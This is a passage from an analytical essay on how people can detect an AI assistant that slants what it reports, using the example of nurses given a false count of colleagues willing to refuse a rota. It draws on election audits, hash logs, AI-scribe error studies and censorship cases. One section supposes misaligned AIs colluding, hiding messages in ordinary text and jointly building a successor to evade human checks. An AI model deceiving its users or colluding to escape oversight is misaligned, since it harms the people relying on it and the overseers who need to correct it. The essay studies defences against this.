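The small model catches more honest mistakes, but it also raises a false alarm on a third of the correct answers, so Beth would soon stop listening to it. The models in this test dated from 2024 and had between about 4 and 9 billion parameters. Larger open-weight models are now far more capable, but they may also be more similar to other models. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 was in the cluster of similar forecasters that Aitchison and colleagues found. Their other open-weight model, which they had trained further on forecasting questions, differed greatly from that cluster and was one of the most useful members of the group. People can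 retrain an open-weight model to be different, which they can rarely do to the same extent with a closed one.

Few nurses would set up such a model themselves, but their union could run one for all its members. The union's technician could then alter its answers. That might still suit the nurses, because the technician works for an organisation they can vote out and doesn't depend on the hospital or its supplier.

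### A competitor's motive to expose misconduct

An AI company that catches a rival steering the rival's own users could win over those users by publishing the evidence. The users would not need to suspect anything first, so this is the only kind of help that could reach people who trust their assistant completely.

A rival vendor must still find the evidence. The digests go to the nurses, so a rival sees them only if a customer passes them on. It can test the product from outside, much as Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt X's explanation feature from its published instructions, but a hospital's instructions to its assistant are private. An assistant that steers one group of 400 people for one week would leave little for an outsider to test.

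A competitor may also stay quiet because it does something similar itself, sells to the same hospitals, or fears that a scandal would put people off AI assistants in general. If it does speak up, the accused company can dismiss the report as marketing. Its accusation is therefore more useful when it comes with original messages and digests that the nurses can compare for themselves.

### Whether misaligned AIs would side with each other

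A rival company's AI is a less reliable check on a misaligned AI if it has its own reason to join the deception. Some people hope to play misaligned AIs off against each other. If several AIs have goals that conflict with ours, their goals probably conflict with one another's too, so one might gain by reporting another.

Rival AIs might not check each other, because powerful parties often combine against weaker ones even when they dislike each other. AIs might find this especially easy. If better reasoners come to think in more similar ways, each could predict what the others would do and cooperate without exchanging a message. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives modest evidence that AIs can predict each other. Different models trying to give the same answer without communicating succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 31% for people. AIs might also hide messages in ordinary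 text, or inspect each other's code to check that a promise was sincere. They could build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals, which would settle in advance how to divide the gains. People could do none of this and would miss most of the bargaining. On this view, the side that communicates faster and more often gets the better deal, as when two colonial powers realize that a local leader is trying to set them against each other.

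One reply, also from colonial history, is that the powers did fight one another for territory, and the peoples they encountered sometimes did better or worse depending on which power they sided with. Another is that an AI built to keep no memory between tasks and to exchange only short messages in a fixed format has little opportunity to negotiate.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate with each other much better than people can, but he expects this ability to grow gradually, to vary from one AI to another, and not to follow automatically from greater intelligence. He thinks people will probably hand over control of the world while AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating. If so, people will never face a perfectly united group of AIs while humans are still in charge. He adds that even the strong usually lose less through law, trade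 and compromise than through conflict, so a group that coordinates unusually well need not overthrow the legal system.

The disagreement over whether rival AIs are a useful check is largely about timing. If AIs learn to make reliable deals with each other before people have other ways of checking them, a rival AI gives little protection. If they learn to do so only afterward, rivals are useful in the meantime. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI agents already collude without anyone telling them to.

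In the nurses' case, even two deceptive AIs would have to tell Beth the same lie. If her assistant has told her 100, a rival covering for it would have to give a similar number. If the rival had no contact with the assistant and Beth hadn't mentioned the figure, it would have to guess, and an answer of 170 would make her suspicious of both. She should therefore give the rival the original messages without mentioning the first answer.

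### How the nurses could use a rival

Suppose a ward representative has all 400 nurses' replies about the rota. She could give them to a rival vendor's AI, but that would tell another company which nurses are willing to refuse. A model on the union's own computer would avoid this. Either way, she should ask for a list showing how the AI classified each reply, rather than just a total, so that she can check the results against the messages.

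If the AI were hiding enough refusals to stop the nurses, at least 90 of the 250 or so people it listed as unwilling would in fact be willing. The representative could pick ten names at random from that part of the list and read their replies herself. She would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.64¹⁰) of finding at least one mistake. In a close case, where hiding ten refusals was enough, she would find a mistake less than half the time and would have to read many more replies.

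This works only if the hospital's assistant did not soften the replies before the nurses sent them. If it did, each nurse could still correct her own entry when the representative showed it to her in person. But only the representative would have seen the whole list, and the other nurses would need a record of the result that they could all trust.

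## Institutional records

A record preserves what people said or decided before anyone had a motive to misreport it. Suppose the minutes of a staff meeting in March show that the hospitals' managers promised not to change the rota before the autumn. The promise was routine at the time, and the clerk had no reason to leave it out. By June the managers want a new rota and everyone's memory of the meeting favours one side, but the minutes were written before the dispute began.

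Strangers can also check a record. If Amira signs a sheet saying she will refuse the rota, Carol can look at the signature instead of taking Beth's word for it, and so can a nurse at a hospital where nobody knows Amira. The figure doesn't change as the news spreads, because each reader can go back to the same sheet.

Court files hold the papers each side submitted, so an appeal court can review a decision without relying on the first judge's memory. A land register lets a buyer find out who owns a house without trusting the seller. Ballot papers make a recount possible, and archives keep copies of what newspapers and governments published, including pages they later rewrote. Any of these records can mislead, since a clerk can slant the minutes and an official can lose a box of ballots. Their value as a check on an AI intermediary depends on whether the AI helped to write them, select them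 or read them out.

### Software independence

Election researchers have a precise test for whether people can check a computer's output. Rivest and Wack (2006) call a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed software fault cannot change an election result in a way that nobody could notice. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails the test, because a fault could change the votes and leave nothing to compare them with. Rivest (2008) explains in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* that a scanner that counts paper ballots passes. The scanner may be just as faulty, but people can recount the ballots.

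Some touchscreen machines also print each voter's choices on paper behind a plastic window. Rivest and Wack counted these machines as software-independent. Verified Voting, an American election-security group, considers the printouts weaker than ballots that voters mark themselves, because a voter may not look at the printout or spot a mistake in it. If the machine prints the wrong name and the voter misses it, a recount of the paper will repeat the error.

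The test is useful for AI because nobody has to inspect or understand the software. By analogy, an AI-mediated decision is software-independent if people can still find out when an unnoticed error or slant in the AI has changed the decision. Suppose the hospitals' board invites written comments on the rota and receives 400, which an AI summarises, reporting that 25% of staff would refuse. If the board keeps only this report, nobody can discover a slant. If it keeps the comments as staff wrote them and opens them to inspection, anyone can pick 20 at random and read them. If the report is right, about five of the 20 should be refusals. If 60% of the comments are really refusals, the chance of finding five or fewer is about 0.2%.

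The records compared must have separate origins. NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* cites a definition of an audit as a check that records from different processes agree. An AI's summary of a meeting and the same AI's list of action points come from one process, so their agreement proves little.

Software independence makes errors detectable, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will detect them or be able to correct them in time. Election researchers call a system "strongly software independent" if people can also recover the correct result without rerunning the election. The nurses need this stronger property because the rota may take effect before they could organise a second count.

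### How a sample of ballots can confirm an election

A risk-limiting audit checks a computer's count against paper ballots. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) describes these audits as detecting and correcting errors that change an outcome, whether from hacking, misconfiguration or human mistakes. In the ballot-polling version, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by eye until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand.

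The risk limit, α, is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. According to *Auditing Elections*, a 5% risk limit gives at least a 95% chance of a full hand count if that count would show a different winner.

Suppose the machines report that candidate A beat candidate B by 55% to 45%, a margin m of 10%. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, each time they draw a ballot for A, and by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, each time they draw one for B. They accept the result once the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a risk limit α of 5%.

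If the election was really a tie, the two kinds of ballot are equally common, and the score has no tendency to rise on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. The chance is smaller still if A lost. If A really won by ten points, however, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of about m²/2, or 0.005, with each ballot. It has to reach ln 20, which is about 3, so the auditors should expect to draw about 3/0.005, or 600 ballots. The general formula for the expected sample is

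2 · ln(1/α) / m².

Ottoboni and colleagues give the same formula and figure of about 600. A slightly fuller formula in *RAIRE* (2019) gives 608. *ClipAudit* (2017) compares the formula with experimental results for an election with 50,000 ballots, a 20-point margin and a risk limit of 10%. The formula predicts 115 ballots, and the experiments needed 119 on average.

Officials who plan for the expected number of ballots will often have to draw more. Ottoboni and colleagues estimate that the expected number is enough only slightly more than half the time, and that drawing two to four times as many gives about a 90% chance of finishing in one round. The last three columns of the table show the sampling rates from their simulations as numbers of ballots.

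| Margin | Expected sample from the formula | Sample for a 90% chance of finishing, 100,000 votes cast | 1 million votes cast | 10 million votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 2,400 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 2% | 15,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 42,000 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 62,000 | 142,000 | 166,000 |

When the margin is 5% or more, the size of the electorate has almost no effect on how many ballots must be sampled to check the result. It matters in close elections because the sample becomes a large share of the ballots. A few officials could therefore check a clear result in a country of any size, even if AI ran every other part of the count.

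Other kinds of audit can take much more or less work. Georgia's 2022 audit, which compared whole batches of ballots with the machines' totals, tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) calculates that a newer method would have needed about 1,300 ballot cards.

### What an audit needs

An election audit depends on reliable paper ballots. Voters must have marked the ballots themselves, or at least checked them, and officials must know where they all are and have access to them. Someone who can swap ballots between the count and the audit can make the paper match a false result. Ottoboni and colleagues suggest drawing the sample in polling places on election night, partly because this leaves less time for ballots to go missing.

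The sample must also be unpredictable. Colorado rolls ten-sided dice 20 times at a public ceremony, and the resulting number determines which ballots the auditors will read. Ottoboni and colleagues warn that an adversary who learned the number before officials had fixed the order of the ballots could arrange for the sample to support a dishonest result.

Finally, people have to carry out the check. Anyone with the dice rolls can work out which ballots the auditors should have read, but only people in the room can confirm that the auditors read those ballots. Poll workers are tired at the end of election day, so officials may be tempted to have an AI read photographs of the ballots, which would mean comparing one piece of software with another.

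### Public append-only logs

Elections have sealed ballot boxes and observers, but most institutional records sit on a computer that somebody controls. A public append-only log makes these records harder to alter secretly, because people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence.

These logs use a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The log combines each entry with the fingerprint before it:

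hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where H is the hash function and hₙ is the fingerprint after entry n. If someone alters entry 3 in a log of 100, the third fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. A nurse who copied the hundredth fingerprint onto paper could recalculate it from the log and discover the change. Larger logs arrange the fingerprints in a tree, so that she could check one entry among a million with only about 20 of them.

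Web browsers use logs of this kind to guard against impostors. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued a false certificate for Google. Someone used it to spy on people in Iran. Browsers such as Chrome now require certificates to appear in public logs. A certificate's appearance in a log doesn't prove that it is genuine, but Google can search the logs for certificates it never requested.

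An entry can therefore be false when it is recorded and still pass every check on the log. If an assistant softens Amira's refusal before it is logged, the log will preserve the softened version. A log of the nurses' daily digests would likewise preserve the false figure of 100, though the hospital could not later deny having sent it.

The operator could also keep two logs and show a different one to each hospital. Both would pass the fingerprint test, so the nurses would discover the deception only by comparing the two hospitals' latest fingerprints, for example by pinning them to the noticeboards every Friday.

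### When AI writes the first version

People traditionally wrote official records themselves and used computers to store them. AI now drafts clinical notes, police reports and meeting minutes. This weakens the reason for trusting a record, because the AI may have introduced a mistake before anyone finalized the text.

There is good evidence about clinical notes. An AI "scribe" listens to a doctor and patient and drafts the note that goes into the patient's file. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a trial in 2024 in which 31 Californian doctors created 7,545 notes with a scribe. The doctors checked 356 of the drafts and found that

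- 18% left out something the doctor would have included,
- 11.5% contained something the AI had made up,
- 9.3% included or misattributed something from the conversation by mistake, and
- 5.3% had an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it.

One draft wrongly described a patient as diabetic. About two-thirds of the drafts raised no concerns. The doctors had volunteered for the trial. They rated their own patients' notes from memory, usually within hours, so they may not have noticed when a draft left out details they had forgotten.

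Doctors are supposed to correct the drafts before signing them. In the 960 notes for which the supplier could provide figures, they typically changed about 9% of the words, and they left 15% of the notes unchanged. If the unchanged drafts were as likely as the others to contain a serious error, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered patients' files with such an error uncorrected. The true number may be lower, because doctors probably left good drafts alone more often, or higher, because a doctor can edit a note and still miss the error.

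Tests of other scribes have found similar problems. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that evaluators found inaccuracies in notes from most of the 20 suppliers that the province approved. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, nine systems invented information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed important details about mental health in at least one test. These counts don't show how often each system made mistakes. The tests used simulated consultations and, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), took place before the province recommended the scribes in 2024, so current products may do better.

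An AI scribe can also make an earlier mistake permanent. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes a simulation with 20 interpreting errors, in which one scribe repeated 11 in the clinical note and another repeated 12. Errors in interpreting the patient's words persisted most often, with eight of ten reaching one scribe's note and all ten reaching the other's. The test was small, but it shows how a softened translation of a nurse's refusal could end up in the official minutes, where later readers would take it for her own words.

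### Minutes and police reports

Microsoft Teams, Zoom and Google Meet can all summarize meetings automatically. Error rates for clinical notes may not apply to minutes, since a staff meeting has more speakers and no doctor whose job is to check the text. Omissions are probably the greater danger in both, because a reader may notice a false statement, but someone approving the minutes has to remember what was left out.

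Committees usually approve their minutes at the next meeting, which gives members a chance to object. This works best when several members took their own notes. If everyone relies on the AI's summary instead, a meeting of 12 people leaves one account rather than several independent ones. An owner who wanted to hide the managers' promise about the rota could have the AI write only that "staffing was discussed", and few people would object because the statement is true.

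The original recording would settle most disputes, but organisations do not always keep it. Deleting it protects privacy, as with Deutsche Telekom's phone-call notes, but also removes the only thing people could check the AI's version against. A clinic or committee could instead keep the audio until everyone involved has had time to challenge the text.

Police reports show why the AI's first draft matters as well. Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that turns camera audio into a draft report, which the officer edits and exports. In an investigation published in July 2025, the digital rights group EFF concluded that there was no meaningful way to audit the tool's use. The system did not keep the draft, so nobody could tell whether the AI or the officer wrote a given sentence. EFF adds that if an officer generated several drafts, nobody could check whether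 the AI had interpreted the audio differently each time.

Axon replied, in a statement published in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that police departments had long kept only the final report. It also said that an unalterable log records each use of Draft One and that an officer must review and approve every report. The comparison with older practice is partly reasonable, but an officer who wrote his own drafts could answer questions in court about every sentence. An officer who uses Draft One can blame the AI for a sentence, and nobody can check his explanation without the draft, because Axon's log records that he used the AI but not what it wrote.

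A defence lawyer can check the report against the body camera's recording for as long as the police keep it, though this takes much longer than reading the report alone. EFF reports that prosecutors in King County, Washington, have refused to accept any police narratives written with AI help but have not ruled out accepting them once the technology improves. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report.

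### The loss of web archives

An accurate record is of little use if its only holder can rewrite it. The Internet Archive, an American non-profit library, has saved copies of web pages for decades and makes them public through its Wayback Machine. Publishers can keep their own archives, but Fortune (2026) points out that a third party's copy is harder to corrupt and can expose changes a publisher makes after publication.

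Many news organisations now block the Archive because they fear that AI companies will use it to get their articles for training. heise online's *Fighting AI training*, citing an analysis by the journalism research centre Nieman Lab, reports that 382 news sites were blocking the Archive's crawlers in May 2026, over 50% more than in January. More than 340 were local, and most of these belonged to a few large American newspaper groups. These losses matter more than one would expect from the number of sites, because local papers are often the only outside record of what a hospital board or town council decided.

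The New York Times told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine gave AI companies unauthorised access to Times articles (Engadget, *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*). The concern is plausible, but *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that no publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its work this way. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine at the Archive, says it has controls to prevent large-scale copying.

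Some publishers have gone further and disallow every bot they have not approved. Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, adopted this policy in May 2026. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, report that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites now do the same. The Journal's list of more than 60 approved bots includes three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the newspaper's parent company. Under such a policy, an AI company that pays can keep reading and summarising the news, but an archive needs the publisher's permission to keep a copy that people could compare with the summary.

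Most of these restrictions rely on robots.txt, a file site owners use to ask bots to stay away, which cannot block them. The Archive announced in 2017 that it would no longer always obey such requests, though heise online found that it appears to obey the recent ones. Some AI companies ignore the requests. The restrictions can therefore shut out a compliant archive more effectively than the AI companies they are meant to stop.

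The blocks leave fewer independent copies, and relying on one archive is risky. A cyberattack in October 2024 took the Wayback Machine offline for several days. People can save or print a page themselves, but they have to do so before the publisher changes it, when few know that it will matter.

### A signed tally for the nurses

The nurses might as well count everyone; they don't need a national archive or a statistical audit. With 240 of 400 willing to refuse, the margin is 20 points, and the audit formula gives a sample of about 150, more than a third of the total.

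They could pass round sheets of paper with 20 spaces each and one sentence at the top: "I will refuse the new rota if at least 150 others sign." Willing nurses would sign by hand, filling 12 sheets. Representatives from the three hospitals would then count the signatures aloud at a meeting and post copies on every ward. Each nurse could find her own signature and those of the people she works with, which she could not do with the digest's claim that "about 100 colleagues would refuse". The posted total could also become common knowledge.

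A dishonest count would be hard to hide. To bring the total below 151, someone would have to remove five of the 12 sheets, which hold 100 nurses' signatures. If each of those nurses had only a 10% chance of looking for her name, the chance that none of them noticed would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Someone could also add false signatures to exaggerate support, but if only 150 of the 240 were genuine, asking ten signatories in person would uncover at least one forgery about 99% of the time.

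The main disadvantage is that managers could read the names too. Nurses could give the sheets to a colleague they trust, who would reveal them only if at least 151 people signed. If the effort fails, that protects those who signed, but the others must trust her count until she reveals the sheets. A secret ballot would hide the names permanently, but no nurse could find her own vote, and the group would need observers to guard the ballot box.

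The tally would also be evidence against whoever slanted the digests. If the nurses printed the digests that arrived while they were collecting signatures, they could show a journalist or a tribunal that the assistant was reporting 100 willing colleagues when 240 had signed. They would need to keep the original sheets and the dated printouts somewhere the hospitals could not reach.

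## What people did when the main channel was cut or censored

The nurses' meetings, calls and signature sheets only help if people use their other channels when it matters, which is the fourth premise of the reply. There is little direct evidence of what people do when their AI assistant misleads them. But governments have often cut or censored the channels people normally rely on, and researchers have studied what people did next.

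A government can shut down networks it doesn't run, jam radio signals and arrest people for meeting, while an AI company can usually affect only the messages its products handle. But a government can't hide a shutdown from the people it cuts off, and a shutdown is expensive. *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026), by Filterwatch, a group that monitors censorship in Iran, cites an estimate that the shutdown cost the economy 5 trillion tomans a day, or about $30 million at that spring's exchange rate. An AI company can slant a digest for almost nothing, so it can keep doing it for much longer.

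### Egypt, January 2011

Protests against Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, began on 25 January 2011. Just after midnight on Friday 28 January, his government shut down almost all of the country's internet, and that morning it cut mobile phone service in most areas. *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'* (Gerbaudo, 2013) cites estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 protesters in Cairo's Tahrir Square on the first day and more than 200,000 in central Cairo on the 28th. The police lost control of the streets that day, and Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

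The political scientist Hassanpour (2017) argues in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* that the shutdown helped the protests spread. He compared the events of 28 January with a minute-by-minute account of the 25th, for which he used dozens of emails organisers had sent beforehand. The Cairo protests stayed in and around Tahrir Square until the 28th, when they broke out across the city. By six that evening, the army was replacing the police. The technology writer Tom Slee, who reviewed an early version of the argument on his blog, reports that Hassanpour counted eight separate protests in Cairo.

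Hassanpour explains the spread with a model in which each person has a threshold for joining a protest. A few people will protest whatever anyone else does. The others become more willing as more of their contacts take part. Having many contacts can hold a protest back, because someone who knows a few protesters usually knows many more people who are staying at home.

Suppose a woman in Cairo will join the protests if at least 30% of her contacts are protesting. Only three of her 20 contacts (15%) are, so she stays at home. The shutdown leaves her with the five neighbours she can talk to in person. If two of them are protesting, the share rises to 40% and she joins, which may persuade another neighbour. If none of them is, the share drops to zero. The shutdown therefore encourages protest in streets that already have some protesters and discourages it elsewhere, and the total could rise or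 fall. Slee also thinks the model is interesting mainly because it shows that a shutdown changes the pattern of protest. Keating's *How censorship can backfire* quotes a later article in which Hassanpour writes that disruption "promotes local mobilization".

Hassanpour suggested three effects of the shutdown: it turned people with little interest in politics against the government, it forced more face-to-face contact, and it decentralised the rebellion. Slee found this possible but unconvincing, though he admitted he lacked the expertise to judge the evidence. He thought the facts could be interpreted in many ways and that the paper confused social media with mass media. He also noted that the model doesn't represent whether people have any information about the protests.

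The larger difficulty is that Egypt is one case, and much else changed between the 25th and the 28th, so nobody knows how many people would have come out on the 28th with their phones working. Gerbaudo, who broadly agrees with Hassanpour, points out that people had already been protesting for three days, that activists had planned the 28th as a big day, and that the Muslim Brotherhood had come to support it. The 28th was also a Friday, when many people gather at mosques. Even the scattering of the protests may owe something to earlier plans. Aouragh and Alexander (2011), in *The Egyptian Experience*, cite a newspaper account of activists who met in a living room for weeks before the uprising and chose many separate protest sites, mostly near mosques, to stretch the police.

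Interviews provide better evidence of how the shutdown affected individuals. Gerbaudo interviewed 15 middle-class activists in Cairo, finding them through one another's contacts. One described a cousin who had mocked the idea of a revolution through Facebook until the shutdown made him angry enough to join it. Others told him about people who went out from curiosity or to look for a brother or sister they couldn't reach by phone. While the internet was still on, some interviewees had followed the first day's protest from home and phoned friends in the square, an option the shutdown removed. These are the memories of people on the winning side, and the interviewees were unlikely to include anyone the shutdown kept at home.

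Aouragh and Alexander, who interviewed activists and visited Cairo during the uprising, distinguish recruiting people from coordinating them. Recruitment continued without the internet, because activists could talk to people at Friday prayers and call to them from passing marches. Coordination suffered badly. A group of lawyers and human rights organisations had relied on text messages to pass on reports of arrests and injuries, and its members had to travel between cities instead. They could get almost no information in or out of Suez. Protesters in Cairo didn't know what was happening in other districts until they got home and watched Al Jazeera, and in some districts there were only small clashes with the police.

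The nurses would have more trouble than the protesters if their assistant shut down. A protester can see the crowd, and so can everyone else in it. A nurse who wants at least 150 others to sign with her learns little from her own ward, even if ten of her twelve colleagues there agree. A shutdown would give her a reason to talk to them, but she still wouldn't know how many nurses in total would sign.

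### Iran, January 2026

Egypt's government left people some ways to follow events, including satellite television. Iran's went further in January 2026. Protests had begun on 28 December and, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Digital Siege*, had reached more than 100 cities by the evening of 8 January, when the authorities cut the country off. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, combined data from several monitoring groups and found that international traffic almost stopped within about two hours. When monitors abroad tested whether Iranian networks were responding, they received only about 3% of the usual replies.

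The authorities also cut the alternatives. In earlier shutdowns they had kept Iran's domestic network running, so that people could use local banks and messaging apps. This time they shut it down, along with landlines and the special SIM cards that give trusted people unrestricted access. JINHA's *Iran… Twenty Days of Internet Shutdown and a Limited Return* reports that landlines and mobile phones were disrupted for five days. Aceto and colleagues describe landline calls as limited and intermittent, which means some people could still get through.

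Services came back gradually. On 13 January people could call abroad from their mobiles, but the Associated Press couldn't reach them when it called back from Dubai (Michigan Public, *People in Iran describe heavy security and some damage in first calls*, 2026). Text messaging returned between 15 and 17 January, followed by domestic apps and a few approved foreign services. Broader internet access resumed on 27 January, though with heavy filtering.

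People found other channels, but most were small or one-way. Most of the figures in the table come from Filterwatch and from Aceto and colleagues. The Reuters Institute's *How to cover a country cut out from the Internet* describes the radio broadcasts, which an exile organisation in Amsterdam started in response to the blackout.

| Channel | Known reach | Could people reply? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
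| Starlink satellite internet | About 50,000 terminals smuggled in since 2022, serving thousands of people in January | Yes | Illegal, and jamming destroyed up to 80% of the data in some areas |
| A messaging app using domestic servers | Hundreds of thousands of users, by a rough estimate | Yes | Needs part of the domestic network and volunteers to run the servers |
| Noghteha, which passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth | More than 72,000 downloads from 8 to 10 January | Yes, if enough users are nearby | No independent security check |
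| Satellite television | Unknown | No | Viewers can't report what they see |
| Shortwave radio | Unknown | No | Listeners need a suitable radio |

Noghteha's recorded downloads amount to about one for every 1,300 people in Iran, which has a population of about 92 million. A crowd of 5,000 would typically contain about four users, too few to relay messages across it. Friends probably installed the app together, which would make it more useful to them. The download count also excludes any copies that people passed from phone to phone.

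The messaging app reached many more people, but accounts of how it worked are inconsistent. Filterwatch says both that the authorities shut down the domestic network and that the app used domestic infrastructure that stayed up. Witnesses who called the Associated Press on 13 January could open approved Iranian websites, so parts of the network may have survived or come back early.

Little is known about how well Iranians coordinated during the blackout. Monitors abroad measure traffic and responses from networks, and Aceto and colleagues note that satellite and Bluetooth messages are practically invisible to them. Exiled journalists told the Reuters Institute that they had lost contact with their sources. The authorities were also killing protesters (at least 646 people by 13 January, according to activists), so nobody could attribute a change in the size of the protests to the blackout alone.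 There is clearer evidence that people were isolated. A woman in the Kurdish city of Mahabad told JINHA that she followed events on satellite television and had no news of relatives in other cities for two days.

There is also good evidence that Iranians helped each other get around restrictions. Researchers surveyed nearly 900 people in Iran after an earlier shutdown in June 2025. Gazzetta's *Coming in June* reports that 76% of those who knew about software for evading censorship had helped someone else use it, often a friend or relative. (Filterwatch repeats the figure without that qualification.) Hardly anyone learned from a manual. Iranians clearly use other channels when they know they have lost the main one, but in January 2026 few channels still worked.

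### Free access in Beijing

What happened in Egypt and Iran was obvious to the people there. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested what people do with an uncensored channel when nothing has prompted them to look for one. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) describes their experiment with about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. Chen and Yang gave some of them free software that bypassed China's censorship, and tracked the students' reading, beliefs and plans for 18 months.

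Nearly half of those offered the software never used it, and hardly any of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Access was free, so money wasn't the obstacle, and these young people were educated and comfortable with technology.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. For a few months they sent them quizzes about stories in blocked outlets, such as the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and paid small amounts for correct answers. The students began to read these outlets and kept reading after the payments stopped. They learned about events that domestic media had censored, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. More of them also intended to leave China. Their earlier lack of interest could therefore be changed, and it seems to have come from underestimating how much there was to find out.

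Students learned some of the information from roommates who had read the foreign news, but the effect was small. Chen and Yang put both results into a simple model and concluded that China's censorship could survive even if many more people gained free access to the uncensored internet.

If the nurses' union gave the 240 willing nurses a free tool for reading their colleagues' original messages, and they behaved like the students, about 125 would ever open it. The refusal needs 151 nurses who know the true count, so it would fail even if everyone who opened the tool read every message. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the rota affects the nurses' own working week, while most of the censored news did not affect the students directly. But a nurse who reads in her digests that the refusal has little support may see no more reason to open the tool than the students did.

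### The blocking of Instagram

In September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which many people in mainland China used for ordinary photographs. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied the effects in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), using data on millions of actions by social media users. Many Instagram users stopped using it, but others installed virtual private networks (VPNs), which prevent the censor from seeing which sites a person visits. One VPN app rose overnight from outside the thousand most downloaded iPhone apps in China to the top ten.

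China's block of Instagram led millions of people to obtain VPNs, which also gave them access to everything else the government had blocked, including political information. Hobbs and Roberts found that the new VPN users went on to join Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. These users had shown little interest in politics before, but some began to read blocked political pages on Wikipedia and follow Chinese activists.

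This seems to conflict with the Beijing experiment, where students with similar software ignored the news. Scale is part of the explanation. If even 2% of several million new users read a political page, researchers will see a clear increase. The Instagram users also had a reason to open the software every day, which gave them more chances to see political content. Most of the Beijing students had not recently lost anything, since the foreign news sites had been unavailable for years.

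This suggests that losing something they enjoy could push the nurses to another channel more effectively than warnings about the rota would. If the hospital blocked the group where they share jokes and swap shifts, they might all move to another app within a day, and they could then discuss the rota there too. A careful owner would therefore avoid blocking the jokes.

### How much inconvenience is enough

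Roberts's book *Censored* (2018) explains why censorship can work even though people can get around it. It distinguishes three methods. Fear deters people from reading or writing something. Friction makes information slower, more expensive or more awkward to get. Flooding buries it under other material. The Chinese government uses fear mainly against journalists and activists, and relies on friction and flooding for everyone else.

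Friction works because most people have only a mild interest in most political information. If a page loads slowly, they read another one. A determined person will accept the small expense and trouble of using a VPN, but most people aren't determined. When Roberts surveyed city residents in China, few of those who knew about the censorship but didn't evade it gave fear as their reason. More said that they had no need to get around it or that doing so was too much trouble. Friction is also easy to mistake for an ordinary technical problem, since pages load slowly for many reasons.

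Getting around the block was much more expensive in Iran in 2026. The government cut off the internet again when war began on 28 February, and the blackout lasted 88 days, according to Amjadi (2026), *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*. Filterwatch's *The Right to Internet* (2026), based on interviews with 20 Iranians, found that working VPN connections cost between $0.88 and $17.65 per gigabyte, or roughly two to 37 hours' pay at the minimum wage of about $0.48 an hour. Most people whose income depended on the internet paid. One trader said that only three of the 30 or so people he knew still had access, and others estimated that between 10% and 40% of the people around them did.

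Many of those who gave up turned to satellite television, phone calls and text messages. Landline calls from Iran were still reaching people abroad during this second blackout, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal. Others moved to domestic apps that they disliked and believed the state was monitoring. Several teenagers used GapGPT, an Iranian chatbot, because they could no longer reach ChatGPT. Blocking one channel can therefore push people towards another that the same authority controls. The interviews are not a representative sample, and the estimates of who was still connected are guesses about friends and family.

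Much smaller obstacles also had an effect. In the days before the January blackout, the authorities slowed connections in particular districts, so phones appeared to be online but apps didn't load. Aceto and colleagues report that on 4 January, the web traffic Cloudflare classified as human fell to about 35% of its recent maximum, while automated traffic fell less. They suggest that people frustrated by unreliable connections used the internet less, while programs kept retrying. A public holiday on 2 January may explain some of the drop.

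### Blocking gives people a reason to look

A simple rule combines these findings. Someone looks for another channel if

p × b > c,

where p is how likely she thinks it is that the main channel is hiding something important, b is what finding out would be worth to her, and c is the cost of looking.

Suppose Beth, a nurse, would need 20 minutes to collect and read some of her colleagues' original messages, and would give up ten hours to learn that her digests of them were badly wrong. She will check if she thinks the chance of that is more than one in 30. If the hospital blocks all messages about the rota, she knows it is hiding something, so she puts the chance close to 100% and would spend hours looking. If the digests are slanted but arrive on time and read normally, she might put the chance at 1%. A check is then worth only six minutes of her time, so she won't do it.

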